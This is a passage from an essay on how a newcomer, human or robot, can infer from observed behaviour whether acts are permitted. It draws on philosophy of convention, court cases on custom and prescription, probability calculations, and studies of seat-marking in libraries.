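Neither method would have helped in Rome between 8 July and the arrival of the police. If visitors went on sitting there as before, the latest counts would have looked the same as the old ones, so discarding the old ones would have changed nothing. A newcomer who had read the regulation would have known immediately that sitting there was forbidden.

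A rule can also lapse without any visible change. The Los Angeles Times article *Parkers Taking Disabled Spaces Won't Be Cited* reports on a judge in Ventura County, California, who considered a new state law requiring spaces for disabled drivers to have both an upright sign and special markings on the ground. He told law-enforcement officials that where a space lacked either, "it is not a violation for anyone to park". Parking there had become weakly permitted, because no valid prohibition covered it, although nobody had decided that other drivers should have the space. The spaces looked the same as the year before, and drivers who had not heard about the law had no reason to treat them differently.

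## When common use itself makes something permitted

If the librarian has tolerated people sitting on the library steps for years, a visitor could reasonably argue that sitting there is allowed despite the rule, because everyone does it and nobody minds. This claim goes further than the newcomer's. The newcomer assumes that sitting there is already either permitted or forbidden, and treats the number of people doing it as evidence of which. The visitor thinks that all the sitting has made it permitted. If the visitor is right, a high count cannot mislead anyone, because there is no separate fact about permission to infer wrongly from it.

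### What one does

Some rules exist only because people follow them. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a regularity is a convention if nearly everyone in a group follows it in some recurring situation, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. Driving on the right is the usual example.

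Suppose 80% of people keep right on a narrow staircase in the library. Someone who keeps right then meets one in five of the people going the other way head-on, while someone who keeps left meets four in five. If 80% kept left instead, left would be the better side, although the staircase and everyone's wishes would be the same. The newcomer can find the correct side by counting which one most people use, without knowing anything about demand or compliance.

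Objects offer a second example. In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger argued that the purpose of a piece of equipment depends on the other equipment it belongs with and on what "one" does with it. A hammer is for driving nails because that is what one does with hammers. John Haugeland, in *Heidegger on Being a Person* (1982), took this "one" to be a body of shared norms, which arises because people imitate each other and correct those who behave differently. On this view, a community's practice gives a chair its conventional use, rather than merely being evidence of that use. If so, common use can perhaps also make it permissible to sit on the steps.

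Neither example shows that common use gives the visitor permission. People on the staircase want to match each other, whereas someone who likes sitting in the sun enjoys it just as much if nobody else does. An object's purpose also doesn't determine who may use it, as the librarian's chair shows. And Haugeland's account relies on more than frequency, since the community he describes corrects people as well as copying them.

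### Habits and rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a shared habit is a rule only if at least some members of the group also treat the behaviour as a standard for everyone in it. He called this the internal aspect of rules. In his example, everyone in a group may go to the cinema on Saturday nights without there being a rule that they should, so someone who stays at home has done nothing wrong. But if the group has a rule that men take off their hats in church, a man who keeps his on can expect criticism, and the others will regard what he did as a good reason for it.

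A newcomer might find that 95% of people wear hats and 95% of cinemagoers buy tickets, but could not tell from those figures which was the rule. Similarly, the three-year-olds in Schmidt and colleagues' study mistakenly treated an act they had seen once as required.

Hart's distinction also weakens the visitor's argument. A habit of sitting on the steps doesn't create a rule allowing it, just as a habit of going to the cinema doesn't create a rule requiring it. The visitor's claim that nobody minds matters more than the habit. If the library had no rule about sitting there and nobody disapproved, it would be weakly permitted even if only one person had ever done it.

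### One record, many regularities

Robert Brandom, developing an argument from Wittgenstein, argued in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that regular behaviour cannot even determine what counts as a mistake. Suppose that up to 31 May, readers have only ever sat on the chairs in the reading room. Their behaviour fits "readers sit on chairs", but it fits "readers sit on chairs until the end of May and stand on them afterwards" equally well. A reader who stands on a chair on 1 June breaks the first regularity and conforms to the second. Watching through June would not settle whether this was a mistake, because any finite record fits many regularities, including some on which that reader acted correctly.

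The first regularity is simpler, which gives the newcomer a good reason to guess that it is the rule. But if the rule were only a record of what readers have done, the simpler description would be no more correct than the other, and there would be nothing for the newcomer to guess rightly or wrongly.

Brandom's argument therefore counts against the visitor but not against the newcomer's method. The newcomer compares a few possible rules, such as "sitting is permitted" and "sitting is forbidden", and assumes that something other than the count makes one of them true.

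### Approval and disapproval

People's reactions are one candidate for that further fact. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) use these reactions to define norms. They start with conventions, which they define, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, as patterns that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, such as saying "hello" when answering the phone.

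Their test for a convention is to imagine editing someone's memories so that "duck duck duck" replaces "hello" in a fraction f of remembered greetings. If the greeting is conventional, the person becomes more likely to say "duck duck duck" as f rises. A similar edit to a skilled carpenter's memories of making joints would have less effect, because the carpenter has physical reasons for making a joint a particular way.

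A norm, on their account, needs a convention about how people react. Choosing one act over another in a given context is normative if a convention that runs through society at large encourages the first act or discourages the second. What has to be common is the approval or disapproval, and the act itself may be rare. The two properties can therefore come apart:

| Behaviour | Convention? | Norm? |
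|---|---|---|
| Driving on the correct side of the road | Yes | Yes |
| Making nuts to fit the usual sizes of bolt | Yes | No |
| Skilful woodworking | No, people do it because it works | Yes, others encourage it |

Leibo and colleagues add that a convention by itself cannot stop people from doing what they want. The library robots copied one another in avoiding a chair. This is only a convention, so a robot that sits in the chair breaks no norm.

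Cranefield and colleagues used penalties as evidence of a norm that existed anyway, whereas Leibo and colleagues hold that a widespread pattern of disapproval makes something a norm. On their view, the newcomer should count frowns as well as sittings, but disapproval is hard to observe when nobody breaks the norm. Everyone would disapprove of setting off the fire alarm as a joke, but if nobody does it, the newcomer never sees anyone frown at it. Gossip helps, since people can learn a norm by hearing others criticise someone who is not in the room. The newcomer must also recognise disapproval when it occurs. Leibo and colleagues retell how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, misunderstood their repeated warnings against showing emotion in public.

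Brandom's problem applies here too, as he argued it does to theories that rely on penalties. A finite run of frowns fits as many regularities as a finite run of sittings. Leibo and colleagues' definitions partly answer this, because they depend on which acts people treat as alike. Two acts have a similar meaning to someone if swapping one for the other throughout a description of the situation barely changes what that person expects next, as measured by KL divergence. Nobody treats sitting in May and standing in June as the same act, so the definitions exclude the odd regularity. The drawback is that a whole group can hardly be mistaken about its own norms, since its shared reactions determine them.

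That drawback is acceptable for greetings and table manners, but the definition is incomplete for the library steps. If nobody disapproves of the people sitting there, they violate no norm in this sense, yet the library could still make them leave tomorrow.

### A licence from the habits of the country

The effect courts give to common use depends on the kind of dispute. In property law, a licence is an owner's permission to do something that would otherwise be a trespass, and owners sometimes give it without saying anything.

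*McKee v. Gratz* (Holmes, 1922) concerned mussels that the defendants had taken from a stream on someone else's land in Missouri to make buttons from the shells. They were trespassers under the strict English rule, but Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court, held that "A license may be implied from the habits of the country," because Americans customarily wandered, shot and fished over large stretches of unfenced and uncultivated land until the owner forbade it. There was evidence of the practice in that region, and Missouri's statutory prohibitions covered only enclosed or cultivated land and private ponds.

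Holmes still left it to a jury to decide whether the defendants could rely on the custom at all, and whether a custom of occasional taking could cover work on such a large and systematic scale. Counting the people who take mussels would miss this difference in scale, because someone who takes a handful and someone who supplies a button factory each count as one.

The same kind of licence lets strangers walk up to a front door. In *Florida v. Jardines*, Scalia (2013) wrote that visitors may come up the front path, knock promptly, wait briefly and then leave unless invited to stay. He added that Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters generally manage this without legal training.

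This licence covers even pedlars, whom many householders would rather not see, because it does not depend on each householder's private wishes. If seven of the ten households on a street dislike pedlars but none has said so, a pedlar still has a licence in law to approach all ten, until someone tells him to go away. Here common use creates the permission, and a newcomer can rely on it without estimating how any particular householder feels.

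In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court split five to four over how far the permission extends. In 2006, a Miami-Dade detective had walked up to Joelis Jardines's front door with a drug-sniffing dog. The dog paced, sniffed the base of the door and sat down, which meant it had found where the smell was strongest. Scalia held for the majority that the licence is limited to a purpose as well as a place, and that no custom invites visitors to come and search. Alito dissented, noting that the detective had taken the usual path by day and left within a minute or two, with his dog on a leash. He agreed that a visitor may not wander into the back garden, call in the middle of the night or settle down on the porch. But he found no case in which bringing a dog had turned a visit into a trespass, and he pointed out that officers who knock to question someone are also looking for evidence.

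Both judges accepted that custom creates the licence, but they disagreed about how to describe what the detective did. He could be described as walking up to the door with a dog and leaving promptly, which is common, or as searching a porch with a drug-detection dog, which is not. Both descriptions are true, and counting visits cannot settle which one matters, for much the same reason that Brandom's record of the chairs fits more than one rule. Florida also argued that police had commonly used dogs for centuries. Scalia thought this irrelevant, since the officers got their evidence by physically entering Jardines's property.

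Custom is also a poor guide to whether visitors may do things they rarely do. *Knock and Talks*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, explains that American police may go to almost any front door and knock, but that the law is far from settled on what they may do when nobody answers.

### Usual practice and reasonable care

Nineteen years before the mussel case, Holmes had refused to let common practice decide a negligence case. In February 1899, a railway company in Texas ordered a brakeman named Behymer onto the roofs of freight cars to release the brakes. Everyone concerned knew the roofs were icy. The engine picked up the cars and stopped suddenly, a projecting nail caught Behymer's trousers, and he fell between two cars. The company wanted the case to depend on whether it had handled the train in the usual way.

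Holmes (1903), in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*, wrote that "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence sets the standard whether or not people usually meet it. He accepted that freight trains jolt and that railway workers cannot ordinarily complain about it, but held that a jury could find that the crew had a duty to stop gently when they knew a man was standing on ice above them. The company had chosen a convenient reference class, freight trains in general. Sudden stops were usual for those trains, but that is weak evidence of what was usual for trains with someone on an icy roof.

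Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* abridges a 1932 ruling in which a federal appeals court took the point further. Two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs would have taken shelter in time if they had received the radio forecasts, but the only radios on board were privately owned and did not work. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, but the court still held the tugs liable. It accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but reasoned that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device. Some precautions, it said, are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

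That last remark went beyond what the case required. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so the court found no settled custom and never had to overrule a practice that everyone followed. Still, the court's reasoning allows for everyone in a trade being wrong together, which a definition based on shared approval does not.

There is good reason to treat tugs differently from front doors. When tug owners save money by leaving out radios, much of the loss falls on the owners of the barges and the coal. They take no part in the practice, so a custom among tug owners does not show that they consent. But the custom of knocking affects householders, and any of them can put up a sign to refuse it.

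### Twenty years on a footpath

Long use can also create a right that the owner cannot take back, which lawyers call prescription. *Part III Creation of Highways* of the Highways Act 1980 sets out the rule for public paths in England and Wales. If the public uses a way "as of right" and without interruption for 20 years, the law treats the owner as having dedicated it as a highway, unless there is enough evidence that the owner did not intend to.

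Walkers use a path "as of right" when they use it without force, secrecy or permission. The phrase is misleading, because it does not mean that they have a right. When all three conditions are met, the owner could have known about the use and objected to it, but did not. Someone who breaks a lock overrides the owner's objection, someone who crosses only at night gives the owner no chance to object, and someone with permission is there on the owner's terms.

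The owner can therefore prevent the right from arising by either giving permission or denying that the right exists. A notice welcoming walkers makes their use permissive, and one denying that the path is public is evidence that the owner did not intend to dedicate it. The 20 years of use count only if the owner does neither.

The House of Lords (2000), then the highest court in the United Kingdom, applied the same test to a piece of church land at Sunningwell in Oxfordshire. Villagers had used the land for recreation, and its owners had tolerated this. An inspector advised against registering it as a village green because the villagers had not believed they had an exclusive right to it. The Lords held that no such belief was necessary and declared the land a village green. The owners' long toleration did not count as permission, so the villagers' use could lead to a right.

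A daily count of users cannot show whether long use has created a right. Suppose 50 people a day walk along a path whose owner has never said anything about it. On the last day of the twentieth year, the owner can still turn them back. The next day, they have a public right of way. The count is the same on both days, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A newcomer who finds an old notice saying "walkers welcome" can be sure that walking there is permitted today, but should also conclude that the owner may withdraw permission tomorrow. In von Wright's terms, the notice shows that the owner tolerates the walkers, whereas under prescription the owner also must not interfere with them.

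Prescription seems to conflict with the licence to gather mussels. If frequent use always implied a licence, all long use would be permissive and nobody could ever acquire a right by it. Holmes answered that his licence came from a general understanding about open land, not just from what people had done on the land in question. The reference class therefore affects what common use can create. A habit found across a whole region may imply a licence at once, but that licence lasts only until the owner objects. Use of one path creates nothing for 20 years, after which it creates a right that the owner can't end by objecting.

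### What gives common use its effect

One way to separate these cases is to imagine that only people's behaviour changed. If most people on the staircase moved to the left, left would immediately become the correct side. If Americans stopped calling at each other's front doors, courts would eventually have no custom from which to infer a licence. But the barges would be no safer in a gale no matter how many tug owners left out the radios.

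On the staircase, common use makes the majority's side the right one without anyone having to decide it, because everyone gains by matching the others. At front doors and on footpaths, the walker and the owner may want opposite things, so common use creates a permission only because a further rule gives it that effect. That rule also limits the permission, which may last only until the owner objects, cover only the customary purpose, or arise only after 20 years of use without force, secrecy or the owner's permission. The newcomer cannot learn the rule by counting walkers, but someone who knows it can often check whether its conditions hold instead of estimating demand and compliance.

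Where no such rule exists, frequency is only evidence of permission. This is true when someone with authority over the object has already decided, and when a standard protects people who take no part in the practice. The library steps are an example of the first case, because the library has forbidden sitting on them. Similarly, owners let the public wander over open land until they forbid it.

Hart observed that a legal rule normally remains valid even if people ignore it, but that some legal systems have a rule of obsolescence, under which a law lapses after long disuse. If the library had such a rule, years of toleration could still matter, and the visitor might be right about the steps. The visitor would have to ask the librarian or read the library's regulations to find out.

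## Uses that are rare and permitted

A magnifying glass for small print stands on a side table in the library's reading room. Any reader may use it, but only about one in a thousand wants to. A newcomer who watches a thousand readers go by has a better than one in three chance of never seeing anyone pick it up. Newcomers who overestimate demand may then wrongly conclude that using the glass is forbidden, just as those who overestimated compliance were misled about the library steps.

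### A thousand unused opportunities

Suppose that 95% of the readers who wanted the glass would leave it alone if the library forbade its use. With d = 0.001, readers would then use a forbidden glass once in 20,000 opportunities, and they use a permitted one once in 1,000. Both rates are so low that an unused opportunity is almost equally likely either way. A thousand of them multiply the odds of permission by

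(0.999/0.99995)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Starting from even odds, the newcomer would still give permission a probability of 28%. If the next reader picked up the glass, that probability would rise to about 89%. One use of the glass outweighs about 3,150 unused opportunities, compared with six for an ordinary chair.

A newcomer who assumes that 40% of readers want the glass, about as many as might want a chair, multiplies the odds that it is permitted by about 10⁻²¹³. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion that the library forbids the glass depends entirely on the assumed demand.

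A little doubt about demand is enough to avoid this mistake. The table gives the probability that three newcomers assign to the glass being permitted, if they start from even odds and never see anyone use it. The third thinks there is a 99% chance that demand is 40% and a 1% chance that it is 0.1%.

| Unused opportunities | Certain that d = 0.4 | Certain that d = 0.001 | 99% sure that d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
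| 10 | 0.7% | 49.8% | 1.9% |
| 100 | practically zero | 48% | 6% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 28% | 28% |

Oddly, the third newcomer thinks permission more likely after a thousand unused opportunities than after ten. If 40% of readers wanted the glass, a prohibition that stopped 95% of them would still allow about 20 uses in a thousand opportunities. A prohibition on something popular therefore does not easily explain zero uses. The remaining explanation is that hardly anyone wants the glass, whether or not the library allows it.

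### The rule of three

Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has never gone badly wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a formula that they credit to Hanley and that statisticians call the rule of three. If a certain complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

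The 3 comes from a short calculation. If people make a use at rate r, the chance of seeing no uses in n independent opportunities is (1 − r)ⁿ. The limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, so

n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

After a thousand opportunities without a use, the newcomer can apply the rule of three and say with 95% confidence that readers use the magnifying glass on less than 0.3% of opportunities. If the glass is permitted, that rate equals the demand, so demand is below 0.3%. If it is forbidden and compliance is 95%, the rate is a twentieth of the demand, so demand could be up to 6%. The limit on the rate is the same in both cases, so it does not favour either explanation. It would be evidence of a prohibition only to someone who already knew that demand was above 0.3%.

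Eypasch and colleagues also call the limit the "maximum risk", which is too strong because the true rate can be higher, although a run of n opportunities without a use would then be unlikely. Also, 95% confidence about the rate does not mean a 95% probability that the use is forbidden.

People who want to be careful sometimes treat the upper limit as the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that this can backfire when someone uses the number in a later calculation, and recommends being "candid" instead of "conservative". In the magnifying glass example, a newcomer who sets demand at 0.3% because of the rule of three, and then updates on the same thousand unused opportunities, multiplies the odds of permission by 0.058 instead of the correct 0.39, which makes permission look much less likely than it is.

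According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the rule's estimates also become more pessimistic when people combine several probabilities. Suppose a thousand readers pass twenty rarely used objects and touch none of them. The rule puts the rate of use for each object below 0.3%, and adding the twenty limits gives 6% for the whole collection. But applying the rule directly to the collection gives a limit of 0.3%, because none of the thousand readers used anything in it.

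### Why people leave permitted things alone

Low demand has several causes, and what the newcomer should do about it depends on the cause.

Emergency equipment is rarely used because emergencies are rare. As with the delivery robot's recordings, a tally taken on ordinary days contains no evidence about fires. The nearest substitute is a fire drill. If thirty readers leave by the emergency exit during a drill, they are probably following one another, so the newcomer should count them as little more than one use. At 95% compliance, though, even one use is strong evidence of permission.

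Demand for the magnifying glass might be 0.1% among all readers but 50% among those who struggle with small print. If the newcomer could pick out four such readers and saw none of them use the glass, the odds of permission would fall to about 7% of their earlier value. If the newcomer watched readers at random, the same drop would take about 2,800 unused opportunities. But a need is often invisible, as Amir's was to the strangers who challenged his right to park.

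Other permitted uses are rare because they are inconvenient or unpleasant. A chair beside a draughty door may stand empty all winter. The newcomer can wait for conditions to change. If readers take the chair on four opportunities in ten once the weather is warm, the draught explains why it was empty better than a rule does, since few rules about chairs change with the weather. Similarly, when the lift breaks, the newcomer will soon learn whether visitors may climb the back stairs.

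Improvised uses are the hardest to judge. Someone might stand on a chair to change a light bulb, or prop a window open with an atlas. Von Wright's argument that a complete inventory is impossible implies that there are endlessly many such acts. Nearly all of them have a count of zero, so an agent that treated every zero as a prohibition would consider almost everything forbidden. More data won't help much, because the next improvised use will probably be one nobody has tried before.

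### Functions that things seldom perform

An object can be for something that hardly ever happens. Ruth Millikan explained why in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), where she argued that a thing's "proper function" depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Pumping is their proper function because it, unlike the thumping, helps explain why earlier animals with hearts survived and produced offspring with hearts.

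On this account, hearts, or anything else, can have a function even if most of them don't perform it. The proper function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg, yet almost every sperm dies without doing so. Sperm still exist because a tiny minority succeeded, so an observer who recorded what sperm usually do would miss their function.

Factories keep making fire extinguishers because some earlier ones put out fires, though most are replaced without ever being used. A newly invented device has no earlier versions, but Millikan allowed that it can get its function from its maker's intentions.

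A strong permission comes from an authority's decision and stays in force even if nobody acts on it, so a library can permit something that nobody has ever done. A biological function depends on at least some past success, because some sperm must have fertilised eggs for that to be their function.

Most readers never try the emergency exit, and a newcomer could take that as a sign that using it is prohibited. Sperm are an imperfect comparison because most of them fail to reach an egg, and a low success rate doesn't suggest a prohibition. A bee's sting is a closer comparison, since it is for stinging even if the bee never uses it.

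You also can't tell from an object's function who may use it, as the librarian's chair showed, or when they may use it. The fire alarm is for raising the alarm, but nobody may set it off to empty a crowded room.

Function can still be evidence of permission. Someone installed the library's emergency exit with a bar that opens it from the inside and a lit sign above it, which suggests that people may leave through it during a fire. Similarly, a library would be unlikely to leave a magnifying glass beside the small-print atlases if it did not want readers to touch it. If the glass is fifty times as likely to be there when readers may use it as when they may not, and the odds of permission after a thousand unused opportunities are 0.39, its position raises those odds to about 19.

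### What people assume when no rule mentions an act

An agent needs a default for acts that nobody has done and no object is designed for. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) compared two such defaults, "natural liberty", which permits whatever no rule forbids, and "residual prohibition", which forbids whatever no rule permits. Adding either principle would close what von Wright called an open system of rules.

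The two philosophers wanted to know which principle people adopt when they learn a new set of rules. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and describe its method in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*. Participants read about a farm with four barns, where mice must follow the Rules of Mice. The rule book contains only two rules. Some participants read that mice are allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and others that mice must not. All participants then said whether a mouse called Marky may visit the green barn.

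Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people who learned prohibitions inferred that anything not forbidden was permitted (natural liberty), while people who learned permissions inferred that anything not permitted was forbidden (residual prohibition). People who learned one rule of each kind still tended to infer natural liberty, though less so when the act might do harm.

Stegall and colleagues found the same contrast among 80 adults. On a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible), the green barn averaged 5.74 after two prohibitions and 1.93 after two permissions. In the first two of Gaus and Nichols's earlier studies, with 114 and 49 participants, only those who learned prohibitions gave answers that differed significantly from chance. The evidence that permissions lead people to expect a ban therefore comes mostly from the later experiments.

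Nichols and Gaus explain the pattern by "pedagogical sampling", the assumption that a teacher knows the rules and chooses informative examples. If only the red and yellow barns are forbidden, a teacher who mentions two forbidden barns at random is certain to name them. If green is forbidden too, there are three possible pairs, so the teacher names red and yellow only a third of the time. Hearing those two prohibitions therefore triples the odds that green is permitted. One of Gaus and Nichols's participants reasoned more simply that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that".

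The opposite result is more surprising, because a book that contains only two permissions forbids nothing. On a strict reading, Marky is at least weakly permitted to visit the green barn. Participants seem to have asked why anyone would bother to permit visits to two barns if all four were open, and to have treated the permissions as exceptions to an unstated ban.

Young children are more restrictive than adults. When Stegall and colleagues told 4- to 6-year-olds that mice *have to* visit the red and yellow barns, 23 of 33 said it was not okay for Marky to go into the green one. Adults who read the same rules rated it 4.02 out of 6 on average, not reliably different from the midpoint. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which covers 115 adults and 120 children in the same age range, reports that children who learned prohibitions remained restrictive about new acts until age five. This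 fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that three-year-olds readily infer a rule from a single act.

None of these participants had to learn from counts, as the newcomer does. The readers a newcomer watches choose a chair because they want to sit down, and leave the magnifying glass alone because their eyes are good. They aren't selecting examples for anyone, so what they leave out is much weaker evidence of a prohibition than what a teacher leaves out. Each use is still a little like a stated permission, and the experiments suggest that a newcomer who treats it as one will consider everything else forbidden.

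Notices are closer to the experiments because someone wrote them to inform people. A library whose sign forbids food and telephones probably allows most other things. An archive that lists pencils, laptops and loose paper as the items readers may bring in probably doesn't allow umbrellas.

### The cost of each default

Gaus and Nichols argue on practical grounds for natural liberty, the principle that actions are permitted unless prohibited. Open societies keep producing new circumstances, and people can explore them more effectively if they don't need permission for each new thing they try. *Approaches to Muslim Biomedical Ethics* describes the work of the jurist Muḥammad Qāʾinī, who also holds that everything is permissible unless proven otherwise. Religious texts override his default. He thinks it would permit abortion before the soul enters the body, for example, if scripture did not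 forbid it. He therefore has to search the texts for prohibitions before relying on the default.

Natural liberty causes problems when a rule is unwritten. Gaus and Nichols describe a cricket match in February 1981 in which New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. The Australian captain told his brother to roll the ball along the ground so that the batsman could not hit it for six. Officials held that the rules permitted this, but it caused an uproar, and the Australian prime minister became involved.

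Suppose a library forbids one in a hundred of the acts that its notices don't mention. Over a hundred such acts, an agent that assumes permission commits one violation on average, while one that assumes prohibition misses 99 harmless acts. If every act has the same stakes, assuming permission is better on average as long as the harm from a violation is less than 99 times the benefit of a harmless act. But the stakes are seldom equal, and libraries are more likely to forbid the acts that do the most damage.

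Suppose a library robot is leading a blind reader out of a burning building, and getting out is worth a thousand times the loss from wrongly opening the exit door. The robot should then open the door if the probability that this is permitted exceeds about 0.1%. A robot that puts that probability at 28% should open it at once. A robot that has counted a thousand unused opportunities and assumed ordinary demand would refuse, because its odds of permission are about 10⁻²¹³ and no realistic benefit could make up for that. A robot with a fixed default of prohibition would refuse without calculating anything, and one trained by ethics shaping might incur a penalty for going through.

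Now suppose the same robot finds an unlabelled valve in the basement that nobody ever touches. Turning it would show the robot what it does, but might flood the archive. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, the robot should leave the valve alone unless it is more than 99.99% sure that turning it is permitted. Neither the exit nor the valve has ever been used, but the robot should treat them differently because the stakes differ.

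Possible harm can also lower the probability that an act is permitted, since authorities tend to forbid dangerous things. This may be why Nichols and Gaus's participants were less inclined to assume liberty when an act might do harm. They were judging whether the act was permitted, so the size of the loss alone should not have affected their answers.

Asking first, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh's agents do, would work well for the valve, which can wait until the librarian is free. In a fire, the librarian may already have left, and every second spent looking for someone to ask adds to the danger. The robot's designer should therefore find out in advance, when asking is easy, whether the robot may use the exit.

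## Reserved seats and other exceptions for a single object

The reserved chair in the reading room is identical to the thirty-nine ordinary ones except for the card on it. Readers have sat on the ordinary chairs thousands of times, which is strong evidence that they may generally sit on chairs of this kind, but it does not settle whether anyone may sit on the reserved one.

### One chair among forty

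Suppose each of the forty chairs has had 20 opportunities for use. Readers used each of the 39 ordinary chairs eight times and never used the reserved one. A newcomer who pools the chairs finds 312 uses in 800 opportunities, or 39%, which is close enough to the expected 40% that the shortfall looks like chance. At 95% compliance, the pooled record multiplies the odds of permission by about 10³⁰², and the newcomer applies that result to all forty chairs, including the reserved one.

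The reserved chair's own record points the other way. With d = 0.4 and c = 0.95, its 20 unused opportunities multiply the odds that sitting there is permitted by

(0.6/0.98)²⁰ ≈ 1/18,000

The newcomer can use both records by taking the starting odds from the other chairs and then adjusting them for this chair's own record. If about one chair in forty is reserved, the starting odds are 39 to 1 in favour of permission. After eight unused opportunities the odds are below even, and after 20 the probability of permission is about 0.2%. This works only if the newcomer allows for exceptions from the start. Someone certain that every chair follows the same rule would attribute even a hundred unused opportunities to chance.

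The calculation also assumes that the card has been there throughout. If the librarian put it there this morning, the first reader to arrive has only the count from when the chair was an ordinary one. Old counts misled visitors to the Spanish Steps in the same way, but a chair's status can change several times a day, far more often than a city's rules. Suppose a chair gets six opportunities an hour, and a reader leaves a coat on it for 20 minutes, long enough for about two opportunities. If both go unused, the odds of permission fall only to about 37% of what they were, and by then the reader is back.

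People sometimes avoid an object for reasons other than a rule. If they avoid a chair because it has a cracked leg, a newcomer who infers that sitting there is forbidden is wrong about the reason but right not to sit down. An exception can also grant permission. A museum might forbid visitors to touch every exhibit except one stone, which has a label inviting them to touch it. Someone who goes by how often visitors touch the exhibits overall will probably leave that stone alone.

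### Signs, belongings, bookings and priority

A sign such as the card comes from someone with authority over the chair. It applies as soon as it is placed, and anyone who can read it doesn't need to count how often people have used the chair.

Belongings left on a chair differ from a reservation made by the library because a reader puts them there. The library may have no rule about chairs with coats on them, or may even forbid readers to save seats. Others can then infer from a coat that its owner wants the seat kept free, and perhaps that most readers would approve, but not that the library has forbidden anyone to sit there.

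A booking may leave no trace on the object. A study room booked from two o'clock looks the same at one minute to two as at one minute past. Counting uses separately for each hour could reveal a class that takes the room every Tuesday, but not a group that has booked it once, so the newcomer would have to look at the calendar.

A priority seat, such as those on buses for people who find it hard to stand, is open to everyone until somebody who needs it comes along. Most of its use is therefore permitted, which makes the restriction hard to find by counting. Suppose people take the seat on 40% of opportunities when nobody nearby needs it, but on only 2% when somebody does. If somebody in need is nearby on one opportunity in twenty, the overall rate is

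0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 38.1%

The newcomer would need to observe more than two thousand opportunities to distinguish that rate from the 40% of an ordinary seat. Even then, they would know only that people use this seat slightly less, not when to leave it free. They would find the pattern much sooner by separately counting the occasions when somebody with a walking stick is standing nearby, but they would first have to think of recording walking sticks.

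### Books and coats as markers

In experiments published in 1969, the psychologists Robert Sommer and Franklin Becker tested how well belongings hold a seat by leaving things such as a pile of books or a jacket at tables in university libraries. The more valuable the things were, the longer the seat stayed free. One likely reason is that people come back for a jacket but may have abandoned a newspaper.

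Becker later studied whole tables instead of single seats. According to Tryban's *Spatial Markers Study* (1975), Becker spent three months watching library tables, some marked with notebooks or paperbacks. People waited longer to join a table where one person was sitting than one with only a marker, and they stayed longest at tables they had to themselves.

Tryban repeated the study with 410 students at Michigan State University. She and an assistant each left an open notebook and a book at one place and recorded who sat where at 16 four-person tables. These were in a section with high turnover because students could borrow its books for only two hours at a time. The table compares the two studies' average times in minutes.

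| State of the table | Becker: time until someone sat there | Tryban: time until someone sat there | Becker: length of stay | Tryban: length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | not reported | 16.3 | 77.1 | 46.4 |
| Marked, nobody there | 105.5 | 13.7 | 53.2 | 46.5 |
| One person there | 127.1 | 19.1 | 32.4 | 39.7 |

In Becker's library, a notebook at one seat seems to have made people less willing to stay at the others, though it reserved at most that one seat. A newcomer who counted how often each seat was used would find low rates at the others too, and might think they were also reserved.

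In Tryban's library, people sat at marked tables sooner than at empty ones, and length of stay did not differ significantly. The notebooks did not necessarily attract people, because empty tables are presumably more common when the library is quiet and few people are arriving. The desk lent only about half as many books in the last hour of observation as in the first, which suggests that the library did become quieter. Neither study's averages show how often people took the marked seat itself rather than another at the same table.

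A coat on a chair may not reserve it for anyone. In Tryban's study, about 31% of the students who sat down alone at an empty table also put coats or books on or in front of another chair. She did the study in January, when everyone arrived in a winter coat and had to put it somewhere, so a coat beside an occupied seat could be there to save a place for a friend, to keep strangers away or just to dry. Anyone who wants the chair can ask the coat's owner, who is there and can move it.

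### What the neighbours do

If the owner is away, a newcomer who takes the seat may learn from the neighbours' reactions that it is taken. In Arenson (1977), *Reactions to invasions of marked seats at a race track*, four women students deliberately sat in empty seats in unreserved parts of the grandstand that people had marked with newspapers, handkerchiefs or clothing. A neighbour was present on 32 of the 39 occasions and defended the seat on 20.

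The other 12 neighbours did not object. If that share is typical, and neighbours never object when someone takes a free seat, silence is 0.375 times as likely when the seat is taken as when it is free, so it raises the odds that the seat is free by a factor of about 2.7. Silence is therefore useful but far from conclusive evidence that a seat is free, while an objection is much stronger evidence that it is taken.

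In a library, a lack of objection is even weaker evidence of permission. *Territorial Markers* (Hoppe, Greene and Kenny, 1972) reports that neighbours tend not to protect a marked place unless someone has asked them to. Becker recorded no case in which the first person at a table asked a second to leave.

Hoppe and colleagues also tested explicit requests to save a seat. An accomplice sat near a student in a university library for a short time, asked the student to save the place, and left. The same proportion of students defended the place whether the accomplice left three paperbacks behind or nothing. In the 1969 experiments, neighbours were less willing to defend a seat the longer its owner was away, and more willing if the owner had chatted to them first.

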